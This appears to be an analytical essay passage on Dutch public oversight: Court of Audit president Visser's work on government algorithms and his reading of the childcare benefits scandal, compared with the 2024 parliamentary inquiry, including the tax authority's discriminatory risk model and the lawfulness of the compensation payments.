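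A duty of this kind probably belongs in administrative law more than in an auditor's checklist. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had already published advice on algorithmic decisions and the general administrative law act. In a 2022 Tweede Kamer debate, a member complained that the cabinet had not replied to the advice after a year.

### The government's replies

The cabinet readily accepted the first report. In a letter to Visser dated 22 December 2020, the interior ministry wrote that it recognised the conclusions (Ministerie van BZK, 2020). The state secretary called the recommendations constructive and pointed to work already under way on common terms and quality requirements.

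After the 2022 audit, the state secretary for digitalisation promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations concerned and to inform the House before the summer. The police and the migration service were less accommodating. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their responses "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions, and it wanted the responsible minister to intervene. The state secretary coordinated digital policy, but another minister was responsible for the police, so her promise did little to ensure that the police would act.

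In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government stressed that certain schemes determined people's rights using technically simple rules from legislation, without machine learning. This was a reasonable response to fears about unexplainable AI, but it did not address the audit, since weak access controls are just as dangerous in a simple system.

Parliament was also slow to deal with the 2021 report, which was still on the agenda when a House committee debated algorithms on 15 February 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). Visser had left the Court of Audit by then. A month later, in a Senate debate recorded by the Eerste Kamer, a speaker argued that the government's use of AI was further strengthening an already dominant executive.

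### The register and the new supervisors

In December 2022 the government opened a public algorithm register, which came close to what the Court of Audit had recommended. But publishing information does not make it understandable, as the auditors had seen with privacy statements. A general description of an algorithm may help a journalist or a member of parliament ask a good question, but someone who has lost a benefit needs to know what happened in their own case.

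In October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations, and only 5% of them were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. These figures are not comparable with the dozens of algorithms in the 2021 survey, which used different criteria and included simple decision trees. But the earlier complaint that the government does not know what it is using or what might go wrong still applied.

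The audit framework still belongs to the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which publishes it online with its sources. Other bodies now share the supervision, and the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) coordinates the regulators that deal with algorithms and AI. In a February paper, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) argued that elected representatives must be actively enabled to keep control of the government's algorithms before and during their use.

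By November 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was the country's fundamental-rights authority for AI under the EU's AI Act, according to the Eerste Kamer (2025). In September it had written to the House's digital affairs committee about protecting fundamental rights in the government's digitalisation strategy. It did not take part in the committee's round-table discussion that day, and a proposal to invite it to the Senate followed.

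## What did he conclude from the childcare benefits scandal?

Visser thought there was little new about the childcare benefits scandal. Three weeks after a parliamentary committee presented its findings, Visser (2021), in *Er is te veel, niet te weinig informatie* ("There is too much information, not too little"), reversed Tolstoy's opening line in *Anna Karenina* that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. He wrote that every unhappy political affair is unhappy in the same way, and that thirty years of parliamentary inquiries proved it.

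### The same train at the same switch

In his account, nobody is clearly responsible. Ministers introduce a project in a hurry and with unrealistic ambitions. Information does not reach the people who need it, and they ignore the warnings that do reach them. Those who carry out the policy rarely get a hearing in The Hague. The political drama therefore starts in the middle, with a row in the media. The opposition then attacks the minister, and the coalition passionately defends the minister.

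His examples went back to the late 1980s, when an inquiry examined a failed attempt to introduce a fraud-proof passport. It found that the House had received little information, some of it incomplete or wrong, and its members suspected that the same was true of other projects. In the mid-1990s an inquiry into a crisis in criminal investigation found that powers and responsibilities were unclear, and that members of parliament had not realised how investigations worked in practice. In 2008 a committee under Jeroen Dijsselbloem concluded that politicians had overloaded education with ambitions and had listened too little to parents, pupils and teachers.

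Two more committees held hearings in late 2020, one led by André Bosman on the agencies that carry out policy and one led by Chris van Dam on childcare benefits. Visser thought Van Dam's witnesses gave almost perfect examples of what Bosman's witnesses had described in general terms.

It is plausible that haste causes policy failures, but this evidence can't establish it, because parliament holds inquiries into failures. Testing the idea would also require looking at policies that worked, and some of those, such as the pandemic wage subsidy, were rushed too.

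### Too much information, or too little?

The essay's title seems to contradict Visser's older complaint that parliament could not see what the government was doing. He took the idea of information overload from the Duivesteijn committee, which the House set up in 2003 after large cost overruns on the Betuwe railway and a high-speed line. The committee found that there was so much information at every level that the relevant part no longer reached the right place at the right time. Nobody had the capacity to select and interpret it. Visser thought this was just as true 18 years later.

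But in the passage he quoted, the committee complained of too little information as well as too much. It wrote that governments informed parliament late, and that they answered the letter of a question but not always its spirit. Members did not know what information existed, so they could not ask for it. The two complaints are compatible, since a member can receive too many documents and still lack the one figure that matters.

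It also describes the benefits scandal poorly. Van Dam's committee had concluded that the wish for a particular political or legal outcome sometimes influenced what the House was told, a problem that more diligent reading would not have solved.

Visser was more convincing about parliament's loss of institutional memory. In 2017, 87 members left the House or moved into the cabinet, taking 438 years of parliamentary experience with them, and he expected a third of the members to leave after the election of March 2021. Ministers and senior civil servants also change posts quickly. Tamara van Ark, a former member who became a state secretary, told Van Dam's committee about a handover in which one receives 80% of the material; at that rate, about half is left after three handovers.

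He asked the candidates in that election to read the old inquiries and learn to recognise the pattern while events were unfolding. He also asked how political parties judged expertise when they drew up their candidate lists, because new members have to perform from their first day.

His own career suggests that this would not be enough. In 2006 he chaired an inquiry into TBS, the compulsory treatment system for offenders with mental disorders. Its report warned against an "inquisition democracy", a term from the public administration scholar Paul 't Hart, in which the hunt for culprits gets in the way of learning. Nearly all members recognised the problem and promised to do better. But an election brought new spokespeople, and media reports about incidents soon reopened the whole debate. The report had not held parliament's attention for even a few years, and a reading list seems unlikely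 to do better.

### What the auditors had missed

On 19 May 2021, four months after the essay, Visser spoke to the House about the failings of his own institution. The Court of Audit had examined the tax authority's handling of benefits for more than fifteen years. He said it had been critical from the start, but "there was more wrong than we saw". According to the official record of the Tweede Kamer, he said the Court would have given a fuller picture if it had looked more at the consequences for citizens, and that it should have seen what was happening and shown it to parliament.

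This was a generous admission, and it undermined his January essay, in which he wrote that everything had already been said and that the information existed but went unread. The auditors could inspect the ministry's files but had not put the full story into their reports, so no member of parliament could have found it there.

The old approach made this kind of omission easy because an auditor checking lawfulness asks whether the state paid and reclaimed money according to the rules. A ruinous repayment demand over a small mistake can pass that test, especially when the courts uphold the tax authority's reading of the law, as they did until October 2019.

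Visser said that the Court would include the lesson in its new strategy, but the strategy preceded the public admission. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2020* (2021) records that the Court drew up its strategy for 2021 to 2025 during 2020 and published it in January 2021. The scandal was already well known while the Court was working on the strategy.

The new strategy was still a real change from the one for 2016 to 2020, when the Court had deliberately chosen a strong financial emphasis, with long programmes on state revenue and on the parts of health care and social security that people fund through premiums. Auditors would now take the citizen's perspective and pay more attention to IT. They would also judge more often whether results justified the costs, whereas before they had tended to describe and analyse.

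In his essay, Visser quotes a 2016 text in which the Court of Audit already took the citizen's perspective, asking where people should go with questions, problems or complaints about government. The Court was asking the right question several years before the scandal broke, but it had not built its benefits audits around it.

By 2022 the emphasis had shifted towards what parents were getting. A section heading in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Ministerie van Financiën* describes the recovery operation for parents as more generous but not faster, a judgement that a check on lawfulness alone would not have produced.

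### Unlawful money for wronged parents

The citizen's perspective conflicted with the rules on public money over compensation. On 22 December 2020 the cabinet announced that victims would receive a lump sum of €30,000. It had not asked parliament first, and Visser told the House in May 2021 that the resulting commitment was unlawful.

Visser's objection concerned the commitment the state made in 2020. Most of the payments fell in 2021, and the first went out in the second half of January, according to a letter from the Algemene Rekenkamer (2021). The error came to €457.1 million, enough for about 15,000 lump sums, according to written answers published by the Tweede Kamer. That was more than twice the €197.7 million that the auditors would tolerate in commitments under the relevant budget article. It was a small item in the government's accounts as a whole, since about 70% of that year's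 problematic commitments arose from the pandemic, according to the Tweede Kamer.

A year later, Visser reported that the finance minister had committed almost €1 billion to the recovery operation without the required legal basis. Permission in advance would have solved the 2020 problem, but this one required legislation.

The finance minister replied that this was what she had agreed with the House. Visser accepted that, but said "that does not make it lawful". He said a democratic majority may approve of something without meeting the conditions of a democratic state under the rule of law. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, he immediately added that victims would still receive their money, and that he could not stress this enough.

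The scandal itself is the best argument for Visser's view that the state should follow legal requirements even when its purpose is generous. Parents had suffered because the state treated them more harshly than the law required, in a political climate that favoured toughness. If a majority can set aside legal requirements for a generous purpose, it is hard to explain why it should not do so for a harsh one. Legislation also makes both chambers consider who qualifies, and gives parents whose claims fail firmer legal ground.

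The obvious objection is that families in debt could not wait for a bill to pass. This has little force against the 2021 verdict, because ministers could have used the emergency procedure, but it is much stronger against the 2022 verdict, since drafting and passing a law takes months. Visser did not really answer the objection in his speech, though he could say that nobody lost anything because of his verdict.

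The Court of Audit found no visible attention to implementation in the hasty decision of December 2020, according to a question in the same written answers. Visser described this same fault in his essay a few weeks after the decision, and the cabinet had repeated it while trying to repair the damage it had caused before. The lump sum did reach its first recipients within weeks, but the recovery operation as a whole was still slow when the auditors returned to it in 2022.

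The auditors also criticised the limited attention to preventing misuse of the compensation scheme. In the Tweede Kamer's *Jaarverslag en slotwet Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld 2020* (2021), the minister answered that he had tried to balance speed and generosity against care. The criticism is normal for an auditor, but this money was for people whom the state had wrongly treated as fraudsters, and each extra check could give them something else to prove.

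At a committee meeting in June 2021, Inge van Dijk, a member of parliament for the Christian Democratic CDA, said she understood why the budget would have to grow. But she asked whether the compensation would remain "an open cheque" or whether the House would get a solid forecast, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Jaarverslag/Slotwet Financiën en Nationale Schuld IX 2020* (2021).

The same meeting exposed a weakness in the system, which has no supreme court to settle legal disputes between a ministry and the Court of Audit. Wopke Hoekstra, then finance minister, recalled that his ministry's lawyers had disagreed with the Court over the purchase of shares in Air France-KLM. He said the lawyers had written the Government Accounts Act and read it differently from the Court. Snels, a member for the green party GroenLinks, objected that this left the House to choose between the minister and the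 auditor who was supposed to check him. Hoekstra conceded the difficulty and offered a technical briefing by his lawyers.

### Was the algorithm to blame?

The tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The benefits department had also kept data it no longer needed on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants. The data protection authority judged this processing of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

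A later parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion. Its chairman, Van Nispen (2024), told the House that the risk model contained gross errors. The tax authority's pursuit of fraud was more likely to hit single mothers, parents without Dutch nationality and parents with the lowest incomes. He called this discrimination and said it followed from the system. Officials kept targeting the same small group because they believed the risk was higher there.

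Visser blamed the scandal on neglect of how policy is carried out. In 2022 he told the House that many problems had a common factor, too little political attention to implementation, and that this left citizens trapped between policy and the service counter. He did not mention the model in the essay or in either speech.

Visser had good reason to look beyond the software. The model helped choose whom officials checked, but the law and the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of it turned small shortcomings into enormous debts. A perfectly fair model would only have spread those debts more evenly. But under a milder law, officials would still have singled out parents by nationality, and Visser's explanation doesn't really account for this. Discrimination is a large part of what distinguishes the benefits scandal from a railway that runs over budget, and treating every political affair as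 the same kind of failure obscures it.

### Blind to people and the law

Van Nispen presented his committee's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024. The committee wanted to explain how thirty years of fraud policy had turned into a merciless hunt, and much of its explanation resembles Visser's.

The law on benefits gave parents an advance based on their own estimate of their income, and it had no hardship clause for cases that went wrong. The cabinet gave the work to a tax authority that could not handle it properly and whose IT system was not ready. When the risks became clear, the authority reclaimed large sums from people with very little money. To carry out more checks, it moved staff from the department that handled objections, so parents waited longer for an answer. Van Nispen also said that much of this was familiar and that people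 had warned about it before.

The committee also found that the cabinet had counted on saving €180 million through a separate law against social security fraud before it knew how to do so. Under that law, someone who had wrongly received €10,000 could have to repay it and pay a fine of another €10,000, even if the cause was a mistake. While penalties were rising, the cabinet also cut legal aid.

The two accounts differ most over responsibility. Visser compared politics to a model train that derails at the same switch on every lap, and hoped members with better memories would see the switch coming. Van Nispen said that the state's blindness was "not a natural phenomenon" but the result of political choices. Members of parliament had actively contributed to the harsh policy, and both chambers had passed without debate a law on linking databases to detect fraud. This is a more serious charge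 than forgetfulness, and the inquiry's evidence suggests it is the better explanation. Members demanding tougher action against fraud would not necessarily have changed their minds after reading about a failed passport.

The committee was also harsher on the courts, especially the highest administrative court, which is part of the Council of State. In May 2022 Visser had still listed "a careful Council of State" among the institutions that stand up to the government.

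The committee agreed with Visser that members of parliament should use their power to obtain information and refuse badly prepared laws. But it also wanted to abolish the benefits system, let judges test laws against the constitution, widen access to legal aid and give people a right to personal contact with the government. Most of these measures would help citizens even if parliament was inattentive.

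Van Nispen's committee did not investigate the recovery operation, but Van Nispen observed that compensation was not going well, was causing more distrust and would cost many billions of euros. Jurgen Deceuninck, one of the victims, had told the committee that he trusted the few people who were really fighting alongside his family. He said the government had once again broken a promise.
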